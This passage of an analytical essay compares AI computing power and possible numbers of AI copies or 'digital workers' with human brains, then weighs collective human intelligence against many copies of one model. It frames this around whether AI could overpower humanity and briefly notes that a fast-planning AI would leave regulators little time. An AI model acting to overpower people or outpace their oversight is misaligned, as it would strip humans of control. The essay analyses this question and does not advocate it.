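| 10¹⁵, which he thinks is probably enough | 200,000 | 41,000 |
| 10¹⁷, the high end of the range | 2,000 | 4.1 million |
| 10²¹, which he thinks is very probably enough | One fifth | 41 billion |

Across the plausible range of estimates for the brain's computing power, Colossus has at least 2,000 times the computing power of one person, and humanity has at least 410 times that of Colossus. The range is enormous, but for this machine it matters less than whether the comparison is with one person or with everyone. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is above the plausible range, one person would have more computing power than Colossus.

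On Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, Colossus amounts to 10,000 brains, and its hardware works out at $700,000 per brain. He had expected a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000 by about 2023. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the hardware works out at $35,000 per brain.

### Counting the copies that could run

The operator of a data centre runs AI models on it, so a more direct count is the number of copies that could run at once. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word. For each token it uses its active parameters, the stored numbers that take part in that step of the calculation, and each of them needs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. This gives the number of copies, *N*:

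$$N = \frac{C \times u}{2 \times P \times r}$$

Here *C* is the peak speed of the cluster, *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice, *P* the number of active parameters, and *r* the number of tokens per second each copy produces. For Colossus, *C* is 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The other three values are assumptions: *u* is a tenth, *P* is 100 billion and *r* is ten. Each copy then needs 2 × 10¹² operations per second and the cluster delivers 2 × 10¹⁹, so the cluster can run 10 million copies.

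These assumptions are consistent with outside estimates for real models. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, and that companies achieve between 5% and 30% of peak speed when they run such models. If the speed of each copy stays the same, Colossus could run 1.7 million copies under the least favourable combination of these figures and 60 million under the most favourable. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words per minute, which would make ten tokens per second slightly faster.

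This count measures how many streams of text the data centre's arithmetic capacity could sustain, regardless of the text's quality. Number and speed are interchangeable in the formula, so the same capacity gives 10 million copies at ten tokens per second or 1 million at a hundred. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives the two separately. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to deploy about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Multiplying these figures gives 50 million human-speed thinkers, which is a fair equivalent for work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, but not for work in which each step depends on the one before.

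### Counting by electricity

A human brain runs on about 20 watts (a common textbook figure, assumed here). At that rate, the 300 megawatts of Colossus would power 15 million brains.

This measures only how many brains the electricity supply could power, if brains ran on electricity. An aluminium smelter that drew 300 megawatts would also count as 15 million brains. The count also falls as hardware becomes more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 each year, so a newer cluster that did the same calculations would draw less power and count as fewer minds. The count is close to the 10 million copies only by coincidence, and the match would disappear if each copy ran ten times faster.

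The electricity figure does help compare the energy efficiency of chips and brains. Colossus uses 1,500 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. If one chip matches one brain, the brain does the same work on a seventy-fifth of the power.

### From copies to workers

A copy that produces text as fast as a person thinks may need far more text than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI tried to allow for this in the autumn of 2025, when it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to deploy.

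Epoch AI began by estimating how many tokens OpenAI's models processed each day. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the main chip in Colossus) for running models, enough to process 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens per message, added a quarter for other customers, and got 20 trillion. Its median estimate was 19 trillion.

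Epoch AI next needed the number of tokens in a human working day. Eight hours of thinking at 380 words per minute comes to about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million digital workers. But judging by METR's software tasks, GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a job that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

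Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain gives about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer. Epoch AI gives the gap as about 500 times, which doesn't fit its other figures. A brain count and a worker count for one company on one day can therefore differ by nearly two orders of magnitude, even when the same people do both calculations.

Epoch AI's method also works for Colossus. Its 10 million hypothetical copies would produce 8.6 trillion tokens per day. That equals the output of 36 million workers at the pace of human thought, or of between 1.1 million and 11 million at the rate estimated from METR's tasks. The 36 million figure exceeds the number of copies because a copy can work three eight-hour shifts per day.

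OpenAI's hardware has grown since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and reports that roughly half of the year's computing went to running models for customers. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the estimate would rise from 7 million digital workers to about 13 million.

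Whether 7 million is a large number depends on which people it is compared with. Epoch AI notes that the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff and that the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million. But the leading AI laboratories have only about 10,000 employees in total, and not all of them are researchers. Seven million workers who could do AI research would add little to the world's workforce, but they would outnumber the laboratories' current researchers by at least 700 to one.

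Epoch AI counts digital workers only on tasks the AI can already perform, and GPT-5 could not do AI research or most other jobs unaided. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation later tried six newer models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own office. In November 2026 it reported that none had met its standard for an employee.

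### All the world's chips against everyone

By brain count, no single data centre comes near humanity, but the world's AI chips together come closer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates their total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026.

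According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the figure covers the largest chip designers. It includes chips that customers have received but may not have switched on, and does not subtract chips that have since worn out. It also compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast on those as on the 16-bit numbers used for Colossus. At 16 bits, 15 million H100-equivalents perform about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. On Carlsmith's central figure, that is equivalent to 15 million brains, or one for every 550 people.

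Estimates of growth vary with the period and the measure. Epoch AI earlier found that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 per year since 2022, and it estimates that capacity tripled in 2025. Its newest figure is for the capacity added each quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

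If the total grows by a factor *g* each year and a brain needs *B* FLOP/s, the world's chips match 8.2 billion brains after *t* years:

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{8.2 \times 10^{9} \times B}{1.5 \times 10^{22}}\right)}{\ln g}$$

With *B* at 10¹⁵, the chips must grow about 550-fold. At 2.5 per year this takes 6.9 years and ends in late 2032; at 3.3 it takes 5.3 years and ends in spring 2031. (Strictly, 2.5 is the growth rate of the additions and not of the total. Adding up the additions year by year, starting from 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, gives autumn 2032, so the shortcut does little harm.)

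The other conversions give different dates. For running copies, the table uses the same assumptions as for Colossus. For electricity, it starts from The Decoder's figure of 10 gigawatts and increases efficiency by a factor of 1.34 per year.

| What counts as one mind | World total, January 2026 | Matches 8.2 billion at 2.5 per year | At 3.3 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1.5 billion | 2027 | 2027 |
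| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 15 million | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 150,000 | 2037 | 2035 |
| One running copy | 750 million | 2028 | 2028 |
| 20 watts | 500 million | 2030 | 2029 |

At the slower rate, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by five years, much as Kurzweil argued about his own forecasts. The estimate in the electricity row may already be too cautious. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put worldwide power demand from AI computing at tens of gigawatts, enough to power at least a billion brains.

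All of these dates assume that the growth continues, which is a large assumption for the 2032 date. Even with yearly efficiency gains, the chips would draw about 730 gigawatts by then. Pilz and colleagues treat one gigawatt as the output of one nuclear reactor, and 730 reactors is more than the world now operates. They expect power to be the main limit on growth well before that, in 2030, when a single leading site would need 9 gigawatts.

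Another weakness of the row for running copies is that its formula ignores memory. A chip has to hold both the model and the text that each copy is working on, and with long documents it often waits for data instead of calculating. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* bases its estimate on memory instead, and finds that the amount shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents (AIs that carry out multi-step tasks) on the most advanced models at once. The formula, at growth of 2.5 times per year, gives nearly 5 billion copies for the end of 2027, roughly 30 to 140 times as many. Part of the gap may come from the estimate's use of models with more than 100 billion active parameters. For efficient open models, which anyone can download, Epoch AI's estimate is also in the billions.

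But the capacity to run agents is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate after 2027, the number of advanced agents that could run at once would pass 8.2 billion between mid-2030 and the summer of 2031. One year of data is weak support for this forecast, which also assumes that running an agent won't take more computing power.

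No single opponent has all the world's chips, either. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. OpenAI's share was about 12% at the end of that year. If that share held while the total grew by a factor of 2.5 per year, OpenAI's computing would match that of humanity's brains in early 2035, more than two years after the world's chips as a whole.

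### Why equal arithmetic is not equal ability

In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That amounted to 400 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, yet nobody knew how to make Fugaku do the work of one competent office assistant. The brain may need more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but missing software is the likelier explanation, because Fugaku would have equalled four brains even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain. If the world's computers reached parity with human brains in FLOP/s but still had poor software, the same problem would exist on a larger scale.

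Better software can also get more work out of the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these factors make "effective compute" grow tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, operators could run ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, more than there are people.

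At tenfold growth a year, OpenAI's 7 million digital workers of autumn 2025 would become 8.2 billion by late 2028, four years before the world's chips, growing at the slower rate, would match humanity in raw arithmetic. Each worker would still be only as capable as GPT-5. Genewein and colleagues point out that more capable models may need much more computing per copy, and that companies may spend much of the new capacity on research rather than more copies. An operator can use the same growth to run more copies of the old model or fewer copies of a better one, but counting minds shows progress only in the first case.

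The human total is also a poor measure of ability. The 8.2 billion brains include those of infants and people who are asleep, and hardly any of them work on the problem an AI company would set its machines. The writer Holden Karnofsky instead counts copies of an AI when he argues that AI could defeat humanity. Counting copies avoids having to guess the brain's speed, but it still requires an argument about what the copies can do together.

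## What groups and institutions add to human ability

Adding up 8.2 billion brains leaves out what people can do together. Many people who doubt that AI could overpower humanity argue that human power comes mostly from knowledge inherited from earlier generations, the division of labour, and institutions such as companies, markets and universities. If they are right, a machine that outthinks any single person has surpassed only a small part of humanity's combined ability.

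### Chip designers on a desert island

In a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski complained that people who are alarmed about AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when it is spread across a whole civilisation. He gave the example of the American television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which the castaways include a brilliant professor who makes a radio out of coconuts, yet they never build a boat. He thought that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

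Chip designers know how a transistor works, but most of the knowledge that goes into a chip belongs to people in other trades. A transistor needs extremely pure silicon, which requires furnaces and chemicals, which in turn require mines and steel, and chip designers rarely have experience running a mine.

In Cegłowski's island example, the Intel designers lose other people's knowledge, tools, raw materials and labour all at once. The example therefore shows that intelligence is not enough, but not which of the missing things matters most. An AI might lack only some of them. An AI trained on the textbooks of every trade would know a good deal that the designers don't. On the island it would still lack a furnace, and without hands it would be worse off than they are. In a data centre with an internet connection and some money, it could order the silicon from people who already make it.

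Cegłowski also expected an AI to need a long childhood, because the first one would have only humans to learn from and so would have to develop at a human pace. Language models have weakened this point, because they learn from what people have already written, and developers can train one in months.

### How a population invents things

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna have a theory of society as a "collective brain", which explains why the castaways would be stuck. People copy skills from those around them, usually with small errors, and combine what they learn from different people. Most of these changes are useless, but occasionally one works better than the original and others copy it. After many generations, a society can have techniques that nobody could have designed alone and that few of its members fully understand. *Eureka!* calls this "cultural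 ratcheting", because each generation starts where the last one stopped.

According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, an innovation does not depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought does not depend on a particular neuron. How quickly a population innovates depends on how many people each member can learn from, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas differ. *Small steps for mankind* describes the individual as a meeting point for previously separate ideas. This would help explain why Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus about ten years apart.

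Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested part of the theory with a computer-based task in which people and simulated learners built virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. They did best when it was easy to learn from others and when the population was large but only partly connected. This is probably because people who can all see each other soon copy the same leading design, while separate groups keep different designs that somebody can later combine.

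The participants' ability to reason also played an important part, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that culture alone explains human ability. It is also unclear how far the theory applies to modern engineering. A hunter can improve a bow by copying and luck, but a team designing a jet engine relies on physics to predict which designs will fail.

If the theory is right, it also applies to machines. An operator can copy what one AI has learned to another without error, and each AI can learn from far more sources than a person could read. Machines seem weakest on the third condition, because copies of one model have much the same ideas.

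### Knowledge too local for a textbook

Some of what a society knows never enters its culture, because it goes out of date too soon. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the example of a shipper who makes his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. He has to know which ship has room this week, and next week that knowledge will be worthless. Hayek, who was arguing against central planning of the economy, held that a planner could never collect such facts, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. He concluded that the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

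A person making a local decision knows too little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that the price system makes up for this. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who don't know the cause use less tin or switch to a substitute, the makers of the substitute adjust too, and soon tens of thousands of people have adapted to the shortage without an order from anyone. Through the market, they have together used knowledge that none of them had in full.

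A superintelligent planner would be limited by the same missing facts as a human one, not by its reasoning power. Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the market's solution. He also allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. An AI that buys and sells can read prices as well as anybody, and an operator who ran a copy in every shop would have something close to a man on the spot in each. Hayek's argument gives good grounds for doubting that an isolated AI could run an economy, but much weaker grounds for doubting that an AI already taking part in one could do so.

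Inside a company, managers have to do some of the coordinating that prices do outside it. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who cited *kaizen*, or continuous improvement. After the Second World War, Japanese factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps. Weyl pointed out that nobody can teach every worker everything that goes into a car, so managers have to bet on which information matters most.

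### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used AI programming library, used the argument against Good's idea that a machine could design a better machine, and so on. He did so in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 November 2017 on his website. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage the following week in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

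"A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," Chollet writes, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, speaking a language of perhaps 5,000 words. He thinks our surroundings still limit us more than our brains do. If brains were the limit, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought impossible and take over the world. Since they don't, he doubts that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve much more than a clever person.

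The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They are good counterexamples to the claim about solving problems, but none of them took over the world. Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that all humans have brains of much the same size, speed and design. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. We can therefore infer little from the small differences between people about what a large difference would do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that no human could.

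Chollet also argues that no individual can build an AI. It takes billions of people over thousands of years, with their books, computers and mathematics, and he concludes that a superhuman AI could no more build its own successor than one person could. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts that a system can speed up its own improvement, but says "no system exists in isolation", so whenever one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He points to science, where he believes progress has been roughly linear even though the resources put into it have grown exponentially.

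Yudkowsky answers Chollet that world economic output has grown exponentially. This reply is weak because output is not the same as scientific progress, and he broadly agrees with Chollet about recent physics, mathematics and medicine. He blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect in a single unified machine. Another explanation is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If each step in a science takes twice the effort of the one before, a thousandfold increase in effort yields only about ten more steps. Ten steps could still matter enormously if they would otherwise have taken a century.

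### Small groups in the laboratory

Chollet and Henrich write about whole civilisations, which nobody can run experiments on. Psychologists have tested the narrower claim that a few people together do better than one. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects some of their results, and in most of them the group did better.

The simplest gain comes from averaging. In 1924 Gordon compared individual estimates of an object's weight with group averages, and found that the averages were more accurate and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. If people's errors are independent, the typical error of an average of a hundred guesses is one-tenth that of a single guess. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, however many people take part.

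Members of a group can also catch one another's mistakes. Shaw (1932) gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups succeeded much more often on the problems that anyone could solve. Two problems went unsolved, but even on those, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the person who made the suggestion spotted the fault.

Part of such a success may have nothing to do with cooperation. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, the chance that a random group of four includes at least one solver is

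$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

A group could therefore succeed three times as often as an individual merely by letting whoever solved the problem give the answer. Four people also use four times as many working hours as one. A fair test of cooperation would compare the group with the best of four people who worked separately.

The advantage doesn't appear on every task, and it doesn't always grow with group size. Gurnee (1936) found that groups learned mazes faster and with fewer false moves than individuals. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. When Taylor and Faust (1952) had people play a game like twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting lies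 than newly formed groups, and cited earlier work in which new groups did no better than individuals.

### Is there a general ability of groups?

Later researchers asked why some groups do better than others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single number for general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, looked for a group equivalent. They tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

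The groups showed a similar tendency. One factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in performance across the tasks. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* gives 30–50% as the usual range for tests of individuals. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that *c* correlated at only 0.15 with the average IQ of a group's members and 0.19 with the highest, but at 0.52 with performance on a separate, more complex task. Groups scored higher when their members took more equal turns speaking and were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because women did better on the photograph test.

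These findings would support Chollet's and Cegłowski's arguments, since they imply that a group's ability depends on more than its members' intelligence, but other researchers have disputed them. Bates and Gupta reported that members' average IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined results from eight independent samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Based on the squared correlations, *c* explained about 27% of the variation on the separate task in 2010, but only about 7% in the combined results. The studies that also controlled for members' IQ covered just 366 groups.

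The strongest support since then comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The team reanalysed 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, *c*, which explained 44% of the variation on average. The way a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by its members' skill and the group's composition. But all 22 studies were the team's own, and only about half had been published. The reanalysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. Rowe and his colleagues ran their own test in 2016 and found that two factors fitted their results better than one, but they had only 29 groups.

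So it remains unclear whether groups have a single general ability. Even if they do, *c* only ranks groups against each other, so a high score doesn't show how far a group exceeds its best member. We also can't learn much about Boeing, which has many thousands of employees and decades of accumulated designs, by studying five strangers for an afternoon.

### Designing an aircraft and playing Go

Weyl said in his talk that superintelligence "is already all around us" in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky accepts that corporations are superhuman at some things. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once.

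He then imagines a company the size of Microsoft that had to win at Go in 2010, before computers could play at champion level. It could find its strongest player and perhaps help that player a little, but it would probably still lose to the world champion, because choosing a move can't be divided among a thousand good players.

The company could ask all of them for a move and pick the best suggestion. If the quality of suggestions followed a bell curve and each player thought independently, the best of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of 8.2 billion about 6.4. Going from a thousand people to everyone alive multiplies the number of suggestions by about eight million but only doubles the best one's lead over the average. Someone also has to recognise the best suggestion, and in Go that takes a player nearly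 strong enough to have thought of it.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", a crowd of thousands. The crowd discussed the position online, with four chess masters to guide them, and voted on each move. Kasparov won, although the crowd had thousands of times as much brain matter. Yudkowsky concludes in the MIRI reply that "Humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently."

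In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a similar game on Chess.com against more than 140,000 people. It began with the back-row pieces shuffled, much as Good had wanted in 1965, and ended in a draw. Carlsen would beat a typical member of that crowd almost every time, so by voting the crowd played far better than its average member, though not better than Carlsen.

Two games are not much evidence, and a vote is a crude way to organise a team. Neither crowd had the world's next ten best players working together full time, which is closer to what a determined company would arrange. World champions employ other grandmasters to help prepare openings, because preparation divides well among several people, even though choosing a move at the board does not. Yudkowsky suspects that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that many companies follow worse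 strategies than their chief executives would choose alone. He offers little evidence beyond companies' visible mistakes.

### Why a thousand workers are not a thousand times as fast

Even in aircraft design, some steps have to wait for others. Engineers can't test a wing before somebody has designed it. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how this limits the gain from adding processors to a computer, and the same formula works for people. If *n* workers can divide a share *p* of a job among themselves, and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

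$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + \dfrac{p}{n}}$$

Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 days, and 900 days of that work could be shared, so *p* is 0.9. A thousand workers finish the shared part in 0.9 days, but the other 100 days of work can't be divided. The job takes 100.9 days, so a thousand people are only about ten times as fast as one.

| Share of the job that workers can divide | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
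|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The formula applies to a fixed job that one person could do alone, given enough time. It leaves out specialisation, so it understates Boeing's advantage over a single engineer, who could not learn all the necessary trades in a lifetime.

It also leaves out the time people spend coordinating, so it overstates what large groups can do. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a thousand form 499,500. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra worker adds a tenth of a day of meetings and corrections to the 1,000-day job. A thousand workers would then need 201 days, five times as fast as one person. A team of 95 would finish in 119 days, and every worker added beyond that would slow the project down.

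A faster mind avoids part of this limit. Extra workers can't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each thought depends on the last, but a machine that thinks faster can. Yudkowsky notes that a company doesn't have this advantage over its employees. Only steps other than thinking, such as waiting for an experiment, would delay the faster mind.

We can use Amdahl's formula to quantify Yudkowsky's disagreement with Chollet, who wrote that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. If we put thinking speed into the formula in place of the number of workers, his guess implies that thinking takes up about 98% of the time that AI research now takes. If thinking took up half the time, the same researchers would only double the pace. A real laboratory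 could test this by recording how long its projects wait for people to think and how long they wait for computers.

People in a group also want different things. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because it could land him in court, and an employee may leak it. Yudkowsky counts this as a weakness of companies, since it keeps them from pursuing a goal with all their strength. These differences also protect everyone else. Yudkowsky notes that even the tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. An AI's copies might have no such scruples, though they might not cooperate as perfectly as he assumes.

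### Whether institutions set a ceiling

Chollet and Cegłowski are right that one person is too low a standard, but their argument doesn't rule out a machine outdoing a whole industry. Yudkowsky spells out the premise Chollet would need to rule that out, which is that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. This is false for board games. People built up knowledge of Go over many centuries by playing millions of games and writing books about them, and no human could have rediscovered it alone. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and surpassed all of that knowledge after playing against itself for three days.

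Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules are exact, a computer can play a whole game in moments, and the winner is always clear. Self-play can't show whether a drug prevents heart attacks, because somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait. The time it takes to get a reliable answer is a large practical difference between Go and science in general, though Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between them.

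Where an AI has no shortcut like self-play, it can still start from what people have written, because developers give it much of that knowledge in training. This reduces the advantage that shared knowledge gives groups over a machine working alone. Yudkowsky adds that an operator can copy what a machine knows, while each new human has to learn everything from the beginning. Institutions would keep an advantage in what an AI can't get by reading, such as the location of a ship with spare room this week, a technician's manual skill, and the legal right to run a factory.

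Companies are manageable partly because rivals, governments and customers of comparable ability surround them, and because everyone involved thinks at the same speed. A company that plans something dangerous needs months of meetings, which gives a regulator time to hear about it. A machine that could do the same planning in an afternoon would leave the regulator much less time, even if its plans were no better. This difference weakens the reassurance some people take from the thought that companies are already superintelligent and we manage to live with them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "precedented therefore harmless".

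## Whether many copies of an AI think better than one

A company that needs more thinking done has to hire people, each with a different education and different blind spots. The owner of a data centre can start more copies of an AI in minutes, but they will all have much the same blind spots. The owner could also use the extra compute to train a more capable model, or to let one copy work on each problem for longer.

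### Training, thinking longer and copying

Genewein and colleagues credit AI's recent success to training ever larger models on ever more data. Performance often follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's prediction error by about the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration), ten times the compute would cut the error by 11%, and halving it would take a million times the compute:

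$$\left(10^{6}\right)^{-0.05} \approx 0.5$$

Measured this way, the returns diminish from the start. But people want finished work from a model, and a small gain in accuracy on each step can matter a lot over a long job. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 37% of hundred-step jobs without a mistake. At 99.5%, it completes 61%.

Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, and they cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Simulations and AI-written data may make up for the shortage, though models that train repeatedly on their own raw output can stop improving or get worse.

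A reasoning model can spend more compute on a question by writing out more intermediate steps before it answers. This improves results up to a point, but brute-force search scales badly on almost every problem, even chess. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need 35 times the compute to look one move further ahead, and more than a thousand times to look two moves further. Good chess programs look much further because they skip most of the unpromising lines.

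James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas think that how a model uses the extra time matters more than the time itself. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they describe their study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose written reasoning resembled a debate between people who question and correct one another. The researchers then encouraged this pattern and conclude that it accounts for the models' better accuracy on hard problems.

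Adding copies of an AI doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but together they could staff an organisation far more capable than a single copy. By the formula used for Colossus, doubling a model's active parameters halves the number of copies that can run.

### What copies can do that colleagues can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more compute. For each, the last column of the table adds the closest thing people can do.

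| Advantage | What it allows an AI to do | What people do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | Take in several books in seconds | Read for hours |
| Speed of thought | Think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once | Think at much the same pace all their lives |
| Memory | Keep far more in mind, and memorise large parts of the internet | Take notes and look things up |
| Independence from one machine | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Nothing similar |
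| Exact copying | Duplicate itself with everything it has learned, stop and resume | Teach each newcomer from the beginning |
| Shared experience | Replay what another copy went through, or pool what each has learned | Describe it in words |

Exact copying saves the years it takes to train a person and also lets an operator change the size of the workforce quickly. The operator could start a thousand copies for one busy afternoon and stop them in the evening, which no employer can do with staff.

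Copies may also be able to learn together. Training makes small adjustments to a model's stored numbers, and copies with different experiences can average their adjustments, so each learns from what all of them did. For now this happens mostly in training, because developers usually freeze a model's numbers before they release it. Copies at work today share what they find through text and files, much as people do, but faster. Genewein and colleagues add that an agent may not be able to learn how to make decisions just from a recording of another agent's actions.

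Management could also become simpler. Large companies need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AI in that job more or less could. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for fully automated firms in a 2025 essay. Genewein and colleagues cite him, among others, for the idea that a group of agents could overcome the limits of any single model, such as how much text it can consider at once, by dividing up the thinking.

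### Why a million copies can be worth ten judges

The advantages of copying don't help much when the copies are all wrong about the same thing. Suppose *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is

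$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent judges ρ is zero, and the variance falls to σ²/*n*. To find how many independent judges would do as well as the correlated group, we set σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub> equal to the expression above and solve:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A million copies with an error correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent judges. Averaging their answers, like averaging human guesses, doesn't remove the part of the error that they all share.

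| Error correlation ρ | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | A million judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If copies of one model receive the same question and nothing in the process is random, they give the same answer, so the correlation ρ is 1 and extra copies add nothing. Operators usually add some randomness to the model's word choice, which makes the answers differ a little. They can also lower the correlation by giving copies different instructions or different documents to read.

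### How alike the mistakes are

Models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

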